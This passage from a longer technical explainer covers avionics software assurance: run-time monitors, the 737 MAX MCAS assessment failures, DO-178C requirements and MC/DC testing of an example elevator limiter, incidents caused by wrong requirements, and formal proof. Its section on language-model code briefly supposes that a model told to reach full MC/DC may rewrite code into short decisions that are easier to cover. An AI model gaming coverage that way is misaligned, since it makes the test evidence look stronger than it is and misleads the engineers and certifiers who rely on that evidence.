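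The separation that makes these savings possible also adds work. Rushby points out that it must survive hardware failures in the mechanism that enforces it, and that the files configuring a shared platform can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Researchers have proved mathematically that one small operating system kernel, seL4, keeps programs apart, but engineers still have to configure it correctly for each aircraft.

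Fixed slots also add delay, because a sensor reading that arrives just after a program's slot has to wait for the next one. Too much delay can make a control loop unstable, and *Architecture-Centric Virtual Integration Practice with AADL* (Feiler, 2018) lists partitioning and fault-tolerance mechanisms among the sources of delay that control engineers have to allow for.

Partitioning does not stop a program from sending wrong data through a channel it is allowed to use. Rushby cites an incident in which an aircraft retracted its leading-edge slats during takeoff because of false signals that the thrust reversers had unlocked.

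The other way to shrink the critical part is to let a complex program control the aircraft while a simple one monitors it. The monitor checks that the aircraft or the commands stay within limits, and if they don't, it shuts off the complex program and switches to a basic backup. Engineers call this run-time assurance and have also applied it to drones and to controllers that contain neural networks.

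The idea fits the credit for independence in the ARP4754 guides, since the small monitor and backup can take level A and the large program a lower level. Rushby argues that it also has a mathematical advantage over two full versions. Nobody can safely multiply the failure rates of two programs, because the same difficult inputs may trip both. But whether the monitor contains any fault at all is a fixed fact, which does not change with the input. So the two probabilities in this case can be multiplied:

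$$P(\text{dangerous failure on a flight}) \le P(\text{controller fails}) \times P(\text{monitor has a fault})$$

If the controller goes wrong once in 10,000 flights and there is one chance in 1,000 that the monitor has a fault, the chance that the controller goes wrong and the monitor misses it is at most 10⁻⁷ per flight. This bound is only as reliable as the estimate for the monitor, which comes from judgment, but that judgment is easier to make for a few hundred lines of code than for a hundred thousand.

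A monitor has to act early enough for the backup to recover, so its limits are tighter than the true ones and the aircraft loses some performance. It may also switch to the backup when nothing is wrong, which could be dangerous close to the ground. If it relies on the same sensor as the program it supervises, one bad reading can cause errors in both.

### How the 737 MAX assessment went wrong

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabilizer to push the nose down when a sensor showed a high angle of attack. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, investigated the first of the two crashes. Its *Aircraft Accident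 Investigation Report* (2019) states that Boeing needed MCAS to keep the handling close enough to the older model's that pilots would not need simulator training.

In late 2012, when MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, Boeing assessed an unwanted activation in a flight simulator and rated the hazard as major in normal flight. In March 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, out of 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel, and kept the rating. KNKT gives conflicting accounts of the tests behind that decision. It states in its factual chapter that Boeing tried the larger movement in the simulator and rated it minor, but in its analysis that Boeing never simulated it.

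Because the rating was major, Boeing did not have to trace single failures through the system, draw a fault tree, or use more than one sensor. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one on any given flight.

KNKT estimated that the sensors on the MAX fleet had failed about once per million hours, a rough figure because it rests on a single failure. Boeing's record for the whole 737 fleet implies a rate closer to once per ten million hours. Both rates easily meet the limit for a major condition, 10⁻⁵ per hour. The limit for a hazardous condition is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so a single sensor would have been marginal at best. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, the rules would have forbidden reliance on one sensor, however rarely it failed.

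The rating depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes four that Boeing based on FAA guidance. Pilots would easily recognize the unwanted movement, need no exceptional skill or strength to counter it, promptly trim away the extra force on the controls, and follow the emergency procedures they had memorized. Boeing also assumed, again from FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and decided that these were no worse than a single one, because pilots would trim out each of them.

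In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore did not face the other effects of a bad reading, such as alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Mechanics had fitted it the day before, and KNKT could not establish that they had tested it properly. The stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground. When the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, well within the time Boeing had assumed, but the stabilizer kept moving because Boeing had disabled the feature that normally cuts off nose-down trim when a pilot pulls back.

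The captain used the trim switches only after the ten seconds had passed. That moved the stabilizer back in the nose-up direction but also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. MCAS acted more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The first officer then took over but did not trim enough to cancel each movement, and the pull needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75. All 189 people aboard died.

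A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the previous evening. They needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned the captain that the aircraft was diving. The captain then cut power to the trim motor with two switches. On March 10, 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 appear to have used the same switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. The recorded data suggest that they later restored power. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people aboard died.

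The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots. It recommended that the FAA make every manufacturer of large airliners check the same assumption in its existing safety assessments. KNKT also criticized Boeing for not updating its stabilizer safety assessment after the 2016 change, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes KNKT's list of nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor and the missing record of the previous flight's stick shaker.

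MCAS did what its requirements specified, so verifying the code to level A would not have prevented either crash. Years before the MAX flew, Rushby wrote that essentially all flight software failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. He saw the weak point as the step from system requirements to software requirements. The MAX error occurred one step earlier, in the hazard assessment used to set the system requirements.

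The version of MCAS that returned to service in late 2020 reads both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts itself off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and it can no longer move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column.

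## Writing requirements, tracing them to code and testing the code

After safety engineers set the software level, developers write the requirements, then the code, and then the tests. A small invented function, an elevator command limiter, illustrates these steps. It runs in a level A flight control computer, between the control law and the actuator. Full elevator travel at high speed could overload the tail, so the limiter restricts the command to 10 degrees in either direction above 250 knots and allows the full 25 degrees at lower speeds.

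### From requirement to machine code

The engineers who design the whole flight control system write the first two requirements. Software developers turn these into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They then write low-level requirements, which state how the software must do it, in enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information.

| Label | Requirement | Traces up to |
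|---|---|---|
| SYS-1 | Above 250 knots, the elevator shall stay within 10 degrees of neutral. | Hazard assessment |
| SYS-2 | At 250 knots or below, the pilot shall have 25 degrees of elevator either way. | Handling requirements |
| HLR-1 | The software shall limit the command to ±10 degrees when the airspeed is valid and above 250 knots, or when the overspeed warning is on. | SYS-1 |
| HLR-2 | At all other times, the software shall limit the command to ±25 degrees. | SYS-2 |
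| LLR-1 | Set the limit to 10.0 if (speed_valid and speed > 250.0) or overspeed. Otherwise set it to 25.0. | HLR-1, HLR-2 |
| LLR-2 | If the command is greater than the limit, output the limit. | HLR-1, HLR-2 |
| LLR-3 | If the command is less than minus the limit, output minus the limit. | HLR-1, HLR-2 |
| LLR-4 | Otherwise, output the command unchanged. | HLR-1, HLR-2 |

The airspeed reading arrives with a flag that shows whether it is valid. A separate computer with its own sensors turns on the overspeed warning above 340 knots.

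DO-178C allows a single level of requirements for very simple software, but the authorities discourage it. Some applicants merged high-level and low-level requirements in complex projects, found late that they could not show compliance, and had to repeat work.

From the low-level requirements, a programmer writes the function in C:

```c
float limit_elevator(float cmd, float speed, bool speed_valid, bool overspeed)
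{
    float limit = 25.0f;
    if ((speed_valid && (speed > 250.0f)) || overspeed) {
        limit = 10.0f;
    }
    if (cmd > limit) {
        cmd = limit;
    }
    if (cmd < -limit) {
        cmd = -limit;
    }
    return cmd;
}
```

The project also needs a coding standard, because C leaves the behavior of many constructs undefined or up to the compiler. For a level A module that passes sensor data to pilots' displays, the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR allowed only a safe subset of C and adapted a commercial tool to check every file against that subset (Kesseler and van de Sluis, 1998, *Safety and commercial realities in an avionics application*).

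A compiler then translates the source into the machine code that runs on the aircraft. All of the limiter's machine code would probably trace back to the source. But compilers for some languages add their own checks, such as whether an array index is in range, and level A developers have to verify those too.

### Reviews and trace links

At level A, someone other than the author reviews the requirements, the design and the code. The reviewer checks each item against the one it was derived from, and checks that it is accurate, consistent and testable. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) describes an independent review for a level B system that steers drones away from other aircraft. The reviewer checked the high-level requirements using a checklist based on DO-178C's objectives, logged defects and sent them back to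 the author.

Before that review, the team had written the requirements in a formal notation and used a tool to search for cases that violated them. The tool found a case in which the system identified a collision threat but did not maneuver. One requirement did not specify when a maneuver had to start, and another did not specify which threat took priority when there were several. The team rewrote both and added two derived requirements, DO-178C's term for requirements that emerge during design and do not come directly from the level above.

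The limiter needs a derived requirement as well. In C, a faulty calculation can produce a special value called "not a number", and any less-than or greater-than comparison with it is false. If the control law sends the limiter this value, neither check on the command changes it, and the function passes it to the actuator, as LLR-4 requires. A developer who notices might add a requirement to hold the last valid command instead. This requirement doesn't come from the system requirements, so safety engineers must check that a frozen command is not itself dangerous. The change also needs new code, at least one more test, new links, and a repeat of several reviews.

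Once the code and tests exist, further trace links connect them to the requirements in the table. An auditor from the authority or the company's quality staff can pick LLR-3 and ask to see the lines of code that implement it, the test that checks them, the test result, and the signature of whoever reviewed each of these.

Tracing the code back to the requirements also finds code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer adds a line that holds the elevator still while the aircraft is on the ground. The line may be sensible, but without a requirement for it, nobody has checked what happens if the ground sensor fails in flight. The developers must either delete the line or write a requirement for it and have the safety engineers review it.

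### Testing the limiter

Testers write tests from the requirements, run them on the target computer, and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. The coverage DO-178C requires depends on the software level and is defined in terms of conditions and decisions. A condition is a true-or-false expression that contains no "and", "or" or "not". A decision is the whole expression built from conditions. The limiter's first decision is (A and B) or C, where A is the condition that the airspeed is valid, B that it is above 250 knots, and C that the overspeed warning is on.

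*Statement coverage*, required from level C upward, means that every statement has run at least once. Two tests at 300 knots, one commanding +20 degrees and the other −20 degrees, achieve it for the limiter.

*Decision coverage*, required from level B upward, means the tests have also made every decision come out both true and false. That requires a third test, at 200 knots.

Only level A requires *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which adds that the tests must show each condition changing the outcome of its decision while the other conditions stay the same. Four tests achieve this for (A and B) or C. Each test sends a command of 20 degrees, so the output shows which limit applied.

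| Test | A: airspeed valid | B: above 250 knots | C: overspeed warning | Decision | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True (300 knots) | False | True | 10 degrees |
| 2 | False | True (300 knots) | False | False | 20 degrees |
| 3 | True | False (200 knots) | False | False | 20 degrees |
| 4 | True | False (200 knots) | True | True | 10 degrees |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, which shows that A can change the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C. A fifth test, with a command of −20 degrees at 300 knots, covers the rest of the function.

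Tests can give each condition both values and still miss an error. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, would give each condition and the decision both values. But both tests would still pass if the programmer had mistakenly written (A and B) and C.

A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. The limiter has three conditions, so it needs at least 4 tests instead of 8. Ten conditions need at least 11 instead of 1,024, and twenty need at least 21 instead of more than a million. Hayhurst and Veerhusen explain in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that, for conditions joined by "and", one test sets them all true and each of the others sets a different one false.

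Some decisions still need a test for every combination of inputs. Suppose a requirement calls for an output when exactly one of two inputs is true, and the programmer writes it as (A or B) and not (A and B). Each appearance of A and B counts as a separate condition, so full coverage requires all four combinations.

Because it requires fewer tests, MC/DC can miss errors such as misplaced parentheses, as Hayhurst and Veerhusen show with this set of tests. If the programmer wrote A and (B or C), tests 1 to 4 would still give the expected outputs and coverage would still be complete. In the limiter, the two versions differ only when the airspeed is invalid and the overspeed warning is on. The correct code then limits the elevator to 10 degrees, while the faulty code allows 25 even though the aircraft is flying too fast.

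Replacing test 4 with one in which the airspeed is invalid, the reading is 300 knots and the warning is on would expose the error. The new set also has four tests and achieves MC/DC, so a tester cannot choose between the two sets from the requirement alone. Hayhurst and Veerhusen found that MC/DC tests are better at catching a wrong operator, such as "or" in place of "and", than a wrong variable. The tests usually catch a wrong variable too, unless it has the same value as the right one in every test.

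### Ten items for each line of code

A careful tester would add five tests to the minimum, for a total of ten. The added tests would cover commands of +30 and −30 degrees at low speed, a speed of exactly 250 knots, a small command that should pass unchanged, and the overspeed warning with invalid airspeed.

Measuring coverage usually means adding instructions that record which parts of the program have run, but those instructions change the program being tested. Kesseler and van de Sluis describe the usual solution, which is to run every test twice, once with the added instructions and once without, and check that the results match.

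| Item | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 8 | 2 system, 2 high-level, 4 low-level |
| Tests | 10 | Inputs and expected outputs |
| Test results | 20 | Each test with and without coverage recording |
| Trace links | 44 | 2 between system and high-level requirements, 8 between high-level and low-level, 4 to code, 10 to tests, 20 to results |
| Review and analysis records | 8 | High-level requirements, low-level requirements, source code, machine code, tests, results, coverage, trace links |
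| Total | 90 | |

The function has nine lines of code, not counting lines with only a brace, so each line comes with ten other items. A real project would review many functions together and need fewer review records per line, but it would also produce plans, problem reports and version records that this count leaves out. The ratio depends on how finely a company divides its requirements. Tools generate many of the links, but a person still has to check that each one is right.

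### Why the tests come from the requirements

A test's expected result has to come from somewhere other than the code, even though it would be easier to write tests by reading the code. Suppose the programmer typed 350 knots instead of 250. A tester working from the code would try 340 and 360 knots, see the limit change between them, and record a pass. A tester working from LLR-1 would try 300 knots and find the error.

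Tests written from requirements may leave parts of the code unexecuted, so testers measure how much of the code the tests cover. Under DO-178, developers must find the cause of any gap in coverage. The tests may be incomplete, or a requirement may be missing or too vague. The code may also be dead, meaning that no input can reach it, or deactivated, meaning that it is there for another version of the aircraft. Developers are not supposed to write a test from the code just to close the gap.

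Rushby uses MC/DC as an example of an objective that serves purposes the standard doesn't state. Its obvious purpose is thorough testing, but it also forces developers to write detailed requirements. If LLR-1 asked only for "a safe limit at high speed", a tester would have no reason to try the overspeed warning at 200 knots, and coverage would stay incomplete until somebody added the missing detail to the requirement. MC/DC also exposes code that no test from the requirements can reach, but that may run in flight under unforeseen conditions and do something unintended. Rushby warned that a substitute for MC/DC that provided only thorough testing could weaken the standard, which matters for companies that want to replace tests with proofs.

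### How many faults MC/DC finds

Industry has long complained about the MC/DC requirement. Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite a 1999 survey in which more than 75% of respondents said MC/DC was difficult to achieve and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Many also doubted that it found errors.

Dupuy and Leveson tested that doubt on real software in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite* (2000). The software was about 6,000 lines of C that kept HETE-2, a small scientific satellite, pointing in the right direction. They first tested it against its specification and found several errors, including a threshold set a thousand times too high. Then they measured coverage and wrote more tests to reach MC/DC. Most of the code the first tests had missed handled errors that had not occurred in those tests, such as sensor faults and corrupted data.

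The extra work found faults that the first round had missed. One crashed the software when a magnetometer gave a bad value. Another was in the check for whether the solar panels had opened. The program looked for the value 1, but a design change had replaced that value with a four-digit binary code, one digit for each panel. As a result, when the panels were open, the program used the wrong figures for how the satellite would rotate. The simulations had looked normal because the wrong figures were so close to the right ones.

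Measuring coverage and writing the additional tests took about 40% of all testing time. However, MC/DC took little more effort than decision coverage, because only 11% of the decisions contained more than one condition and the two measures are identical for decisions with a single condition.

The study is good evidence for measuring coverage but weaker evidence for choosing MC/DC over decision coverage. Only one of the problems it describes required MC/DC to find, and that problem would have done no harm. Decision coverage would have found the solar panel error, although Dupuy and Leveson attribute that to luck in how the programmer wrote the expression. The study also covered only one project.

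Later experiments used far more faults. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues studied four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA spacecraft docking system and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They created 250 faulty versions of each by making small changes, such as swapping one operator for another. They then compared tests that a tool had generated to achieve coverage with the same number of random tests.

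On the four avionics systems, tests aimed at MC/DC or simpler coverage measures did worse than random tests, finding up to 40.6% fewer faults when testers checked only the program's outputs. On the other three systems, they matched or beat random tests but generally found fewer than half of the faults. Coverage worked better as a check on tests that had already been generated at random. Subsets of those tests that achieved coverage sometimes found up to 13% more faults than purely random sets of the same size.

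One explanation is that MC/DC requires tests to show only that a condition changes its own decision, not that the change reaches an output a tester can see. Observable MC/DC, a stricter version that adds this requirement, generally did at least as well as random testing.

The way a programmer writes the code also matters. The limiter's decision could be split in two:

```c
fast = speed_valid && (speed > 250.0f);
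narrow = fast || overspeed;
```

This does the same thing but needs only three tests for MC/DC instead of four. The tests now only have to show that the validity flag changes the value of `fast`, so a test counts even if the overspeed warning is on and keeps the output from changing.

In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) measured the difference by writing each of the four Rockwell Collins systems twice, once with many short decisions and once with a few long ones. For the largest system, which controls what appears on the cockpit displays, full coverage took 27 tests with short decisions and 450 with long ones. The 27 tests found 1.46% of the seeded faults, and the 450 found 67.78%. The gap was smaller for the other three systems, and for one of them the tests found 85% and 89%.

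Testers could close most of the gap by checking every internal variable as well as the outputs, but in the largest system that meant working out expected values for 576 variables instead of 7. The researchers recommend measuring coverage on the version with long decisions, even if the aircraft runs the other version.

Both experiments used tests generated from the program by a tool, which is not how DO-178C intends testers to work. Tests that an engineer writes from good requirements may find more errors. The experiments are a better guide to what happens when a company buys a tool to reach 100% coverage quickly. A company trying to cut costs also has a reason to prefer short decisions, which look tidier and need fewer tests to reach full coverage.

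### When developers can trust a tool

Projects on this scale rely on tools to compile code, run tests, measure coverage and maintain trace links. To use a tool's output without checking it, developers must qualify the tool by producing evidence that it works for that purpose.

The evidence needed to qualify a tool depends on what the tool could do wrong. A code generator or compiler can put an error into the aircraft's software, while a coverage analyzer or coding standard checker can only miss one. DO-178C added a class in between for checking tools whose results developers use to justify skipping another step. A companion document, DO-330, sets five qualification levels. For level A software, a code generator needs the strictest level and an ordinary checking tool the least strict.

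Even the lightest level can reveal problems. When Kesseler and van de Sluis verified the commercial coding standard checker they used, they found that its supplier did not properly control the tool's versions, although it had been selling the tool to hundreds of customers for at least five years.

Certifiers also need a way to check that a coverage tool is correct. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives a five-step method for doing this by hand. The analyst draws the decision as a diagram of logic gates, writes the test inputs on it, and crosses out tests whose effect never reaches the output. The analyst then compares the remaining tests with the minimum required for each gate and confirms that the outputs match the recorded results.

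Developers usually leave compilers unqualified, which, as Rushby notes, is one reason DO-178 requires so much testing of the compiled program.

A qualified code generator can remove a stage of checking. An engineer draws the limiter as a diagram of connected blocks, which serves as the low-level requirements, and the generator turns the diagram into C. Because the generator is qualified, nobody has to review the C against the diagram or the coding standard. Airbus has used one such tool, SCADE, for flight control software.

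Developers still have to review the diagram and test the compiled program. If the engineer draws A and (B or C) by mistake, the generator will reproduce the error in the code. Diagrams also make it easy to accept weak test coverage. Gay, Rajan and colleagues found that modeling tools measured MC/DC one block at a time, as if each decision in the code were as short as possible.

### When the software meets the wrong requirement

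The limiter has a fault that none of these checks would find. If the aircraft is flying at 300 knots and the airspeed reading becomes invalid, the overspeed warning stays off, because it comes on only above 340 knots. The limiter then allows 25 degrees of elevator, which violates SYS-1 and could overload the tail. Test 2 covers this case and passes, because LLR-1 requires a limit of 25 degrees there. A reviewer could catch the fault only by comparing HLR-1 with SYS-1 and asking what happens when the airspeed data fail. Three incidents in service followed a similar pattern.

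On February 8, 2005, a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power on one engine, and a second began to falter, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to be in control. Both had faults, and the one the software selected as healthier could not send data. As a result, its commands to transfer fuel never arrived, and the crew got no warning that the tanks feeding the engines were running low. The crew diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely. The rule for selecting the healthier computer did not include whether it could send its commands. Rushby counts this among the failures caused by wrong software requirements.

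On August 1, 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up sharply while climbing away from Perth on autopilot. Its motion sensing unit had used data from a sensor it had already detected as faulty. According to *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the crew first saw a low airspeed message. The aircraft climbed above 41,000 feet and slowed to 158 knots before the crew regained control, according to an FAA directive quoted in *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control, off Perth*, by a research group at Bielefeld University.

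One of the unit's accelerometers had failed in 2001, and the software had correctly stopped using it. When another failed during the flight in 2005, the software started using the first one again. The designers had relied on the software to keep excluding any failed sensor. Johnson and Holloway examine the case in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*. The unit kept working after the first failure, so it stayed in service for four years with less protection than it appeared to have. Testing missed the error because, according to Defense Daily's *Fault Tolerance Versus Fault Containment*, the tests covered only the unit's original specification and requirements.

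On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, twice pitched nose-down over Western Australia without a command from the pilots, injuring more than 100 people. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* traced the pitch-downs to a rare failure in one of three units supplying air and motion data, combined with a limitation in the flight control software. The failed unit sent brief false spikes in its angle-of-attack data. When the software detected a spike, it used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but if another spike was present when that time ran out, it accepted the spike as real. The designers had not allowed for spikes at that interval. The units had failed in this way only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation, so more flight testing would almost certainly not have found the problem.

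These cases fit Rushby's view that such incidents come from flawed requirements rather than programming errors. The evidence is biased, though, because companies don't publish the errors they catch during development. If DO-178 removes nearly all coding errors, wrong requirements will make up most of the remaining errors, even if programmers make many more mistakes than the people who write requirements.

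Letting people use software before it is finished can reveal wrong requirements early. Kesseler and van de Sluis's team gave its customer four early versions of the display module, and comments from pilots and from the teams building connected equipment led to about 150 changes to the system requirements. But to produce those versions quickly, the company merged its development and verification teams and fell behind on documents and formal testing. The team had not yet done any of the MC/DC testing, which it expected to lead to another version that might invalidate flight trials the customer had already completed.

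### Code and tests written by language models

DO-178C does not prohibit code written by an AI system, but the system is an unqualified tool, so developers have to review and test its code as thoroughly as code written by a person. Qualifying a language model as a code generator would be much harder than qualifying a conventional one, because a language model does not follow a fixed set of translation rules that developers could specify and test.

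*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Umer, 2025) compares checksum code, which detects corrupted data, written by five chatbots. Each chatbot was asked for code that fully complied with MISRA C++, a set of rules for critical software that avionics projects often adopt as their coding standard. The five programs were 52 to 69 lines long and contained between 13 and 67 violations each. The program with the fewest violations did not compile.

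The totals make the code look worse than it was. Twelve of the 18 violations in ChatGPT's program came from a single line of sample data, and only one was in the checksum calculations. ChatGPT corrected that one when Umer pointed it out. The models he tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, have since been replaced by newer ones. An ordinary checking tool finds this kind of violation automatically, so a developer could have a model correct its code until the tool finds none.

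Code that follows every MISRA rule can still do the wrong thing, so tests matter more than compliance with the rules. If a model writes tests by reading the code, its expected results will repeat any mistakes in the code. Giving the model only the requirements would avoid this. A model told to reach full MC/DC may write the kind of tests that did poorly in Gay and colleagues' experiments, or rewrite the code into short decisions that are easier to cover.

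Tests written by a model would not be independent if the same model had written the code. In experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, programs from one model tended to fail on the same problems, which suggests that a model could misread a requirement in the same way twice. DO-178C defines independence in terms of people, so an authority would have to decide whether a second model, or the same model in a separate session, counts as someone other than the author.

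Cheap tests could also weaken the original reason for MC/DC, which was to get most of the benefit of trying every combination without the expense. A computer can run all 1,024 combinations of ten conditions in well under a second, but working out the right answer for each one and having somebody check it has been expensive. A model could work out the answers from the low-level requirements, and a reviewer might then check the method instead of every answer. Running every combination would have caught the limiter's misplaced parentheses whichever tests the engineer preferred. But it would still have accepted, as test 2 did, the elevator moving 25 degrees at 300 knots when the airspeed data fail.

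## Replacing tests with mathematical proof

The elevator limiter takes two 32-bit numbers and two true-or-false flags, which makes 2⁶⁶ possible inputs. A computer running a billion tests a second would need about 2,300 years to try them all. A proof can cover them in seconds because it handles whole ranges of inputs at once. DO-333, which RTCA published alongside DO-178C, sets the conditions for an applicant to offer a proof in place of reviews and tests.

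### What DO-333 accepts

Under DO-333, an analysis is formal only if its notation has a precise mathematical meaning and its method is sound, meaning the method never reports a property as true when it might be false. The applicant must also list and justify every assumption. Many useful bug-finding tools don't qualify because they can miss bugs.

| Usual evidence under DO-178C | What a proof can replace |
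|---|---|
| Reviews of requirements and design | Checks that requirements are consistent and that each level satisfies the one above |
| Review of source code | Checks that the code meets the low-level requirements |
| Tests of the compiled program against low-level requirements | All of them, if the applicant shows that compiling the code preserved what the proof established |
| Structural coverage, including MC/DC | Coverage of whatever the applicant has proved instead of tested, subject to four other checks |
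| Tests on the target computer against high-level requirements | Some of them |

Four checks replace coverage: the proofs must cover each requirement fully, the requirements must specify an output for every input condition, no output may depend on an input it shouldn't, and the program must contain no extra code. These checks partly address Rushby's worry that a substitute for MC/DC could weaken the standard.

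Some tests on the real computer are still required, because a proof describes a mathematical model of the processor and cannot reveal a miswired sensor input or a flaw in the chip. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (2014) argues that testing should be needed only to confirm a proof's assumptions, and that certification schemes still make companies do some work twice. The paper is by Potts, Bourquin and colleagues from the defense contractor General Dynamics and the Australian research institute NICTA.

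### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. Suppose the command entering the limiter can be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. The limit is 25 on one path and 10 on the other, so the analyzer records it as a range from 10 to 25. After the check on the upper limit, the command lies between −1,000 and 25, and after the check on the lower limit, between −25 and 25. One pass proves that the output never exceeds 25 degrees in either direction.

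The same pass cannot prove the 10-degree limit at high speed, because the analyzer merged the two paths and did not keep track of which speeds go with which limit. Merging also causes false alarms. If a later line divided by the limit minus 15, the analyzer would warn of a possible division by zero, although the limit is always either 10 or 25. An engineer then has to investigate the warning or make the analyzer more precise.

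Patrick Cousot's group at the École normale supérieure in Paris made its analyzer, Astrée, precise enough for flight control software by specializing it for such programs. For example, simple ranges for a digital filter's stored values keep growing with each cycle, so Astrée encloses the values in an ellipse, which stays the same size. On one Airbus program, such refinements cut the number of false alarms from more than a thousand to about a dozen. In 2003 Astrée proved that the A340's primary flight control software, 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors such as division by zero, overflow or reading outside an array. The analysis took an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary PC, and Airbus went on to use Astrée for the A380.

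That result is impressive for its scale, but the property is narrow. A limiter that always returned zero would pass too.

### Model checking

A model checker explores every state a system can reach and reports any that breaks a stated rule. It suits logic that stores values from one cycle to the next. The limiter will do this if developers adopt the derived requirement to hold the last valid command whenever the control law sends "not a number".

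Suppose the programmer handles that case by returning the previous output immediately at the top of the function. On one cycle the aircraft flies at exactly 250 knots and the limiter passes a command of 20 degrees. On the next it flies at 250.1 knots, the command is not a number, and the limiter returns 20 degrees again, twice the permitted travel. Tests that try each input separately would miss this, because the fault appears only when these two cycles occur in a row.

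Bounded model checking would find the fault. *ESBMC* (2026), by Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, describes the method in a survey of the checker that Cordeiro leads. The tool copies the program once for each cycle, up to a chosen number, and adds the condition that the rule is broken. It then gives the resulting formula to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Any values the solver finds are an example of the failure. If it finds none, the rule holds for that many cycles but might fail later. A check of 100 cycles would miss the fault in Daniels and Tudor's 16-bit counter, which appears on run 65,536.

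A technique called k-induction removes the bound. Suppose developers correct the limiter so that the held command also passes through the limit checks, and want to prove that the output is always a number. The stored command starts at zero, which is a number. If the stored command is a number at the start of any cycle, the output is a number too, and that output becomes the next stored command, so the output is a number in every cycle. Harder rules may need an assumption about several previous cycles, and k is the number of those cycles.

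The number of states multiplies with every variable, so model checkers work best on logic that chooses between modes, displays or redundant units. Control laws full of floating-point arithmetic are much harder to model-check.

### Proving a function's contract

In deductive proof, a developer writes a contract for each function, and a tool tries to prove that the code fulfills it. This is a partial contract for the original limiter in the notation of Frama-C, a French toolset for C programs:

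```c
/*@ requires \is_finite(cmd) && \is_finite(speed);
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  -25.0 <= \result <= 25.0;
    ensures  ((speed_valid && speed > 250.0) || overspeed)
             ==> -10.0 <= \result <= 10.0;
*/
```

The "requires" line specifies what the caller must guarantee, here that both values are ordinary numbers. The "assigns" line specifies that the function changes nothing else in memory. The "ensures" lines specify what the function guarantees in return. When another function calls the limiter, the tool makes that function's developer prove that the "requires" condition holds. It then relies on the "ensures" lines without analyzing the limiter's code again.

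The tool proves the last line by cases. If the condition on speed is true, the limit is 10. A command above 10 becomes 10, a command below −10 becomes −10, and any other command is already in range. If the programmer had misplaced the parentheses, the proof would fail for an aircraft with invalid airspeed and the overspeed warning on, a case that one of the two MC/DC test sets missed.

A limiter that always returned zero would satisfy this contract as well. To rule that out, the contract must also include LLR-2 to LLR-4, which specify the exact output for commands above, below and within the limit.

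Zhou, Luo and Xu give a subtler case in *AutoFraming* (2026). A C function adds two numbers from a buffer and writes the sum to an address that the caller supplies. An AI-assisted tool wrote a contract for it, and Frama-C proved the function correct. But the contract allows the caller to supply the address of the second number. The function then overwrites the second number with the first before reading it, so 3 plus 5 comes out as 6. The contract needed one more line requiring the buffer and the output address to be separate.

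Proving that the code satisfies LLR-1 doesn't reveal the limiter's remaining fault, which allows 25 degrees at 300 knots when the airspeed reading is invalid, because LLR-1 itself is wrong. Engineers could catch the fault by trying to prove that the high-level requirements satisfy SYS-1. If SYS-1 refers to the aircraft's true speed, the proof fails because nothing connects an invalid reading to the true speed. If they define SYS-1 in terms of a valid reading, the proof succeeds and the fault remains.

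### Verified compilers

A proof about C code applies to the machine code that runs on the aircraft only if the compiler translates the C faithfully. Developers of level A software have commonly switched off the compiler's optimizations so that each piece of machine code corresponds to a recognizable piece of source, but this makes the program slower.

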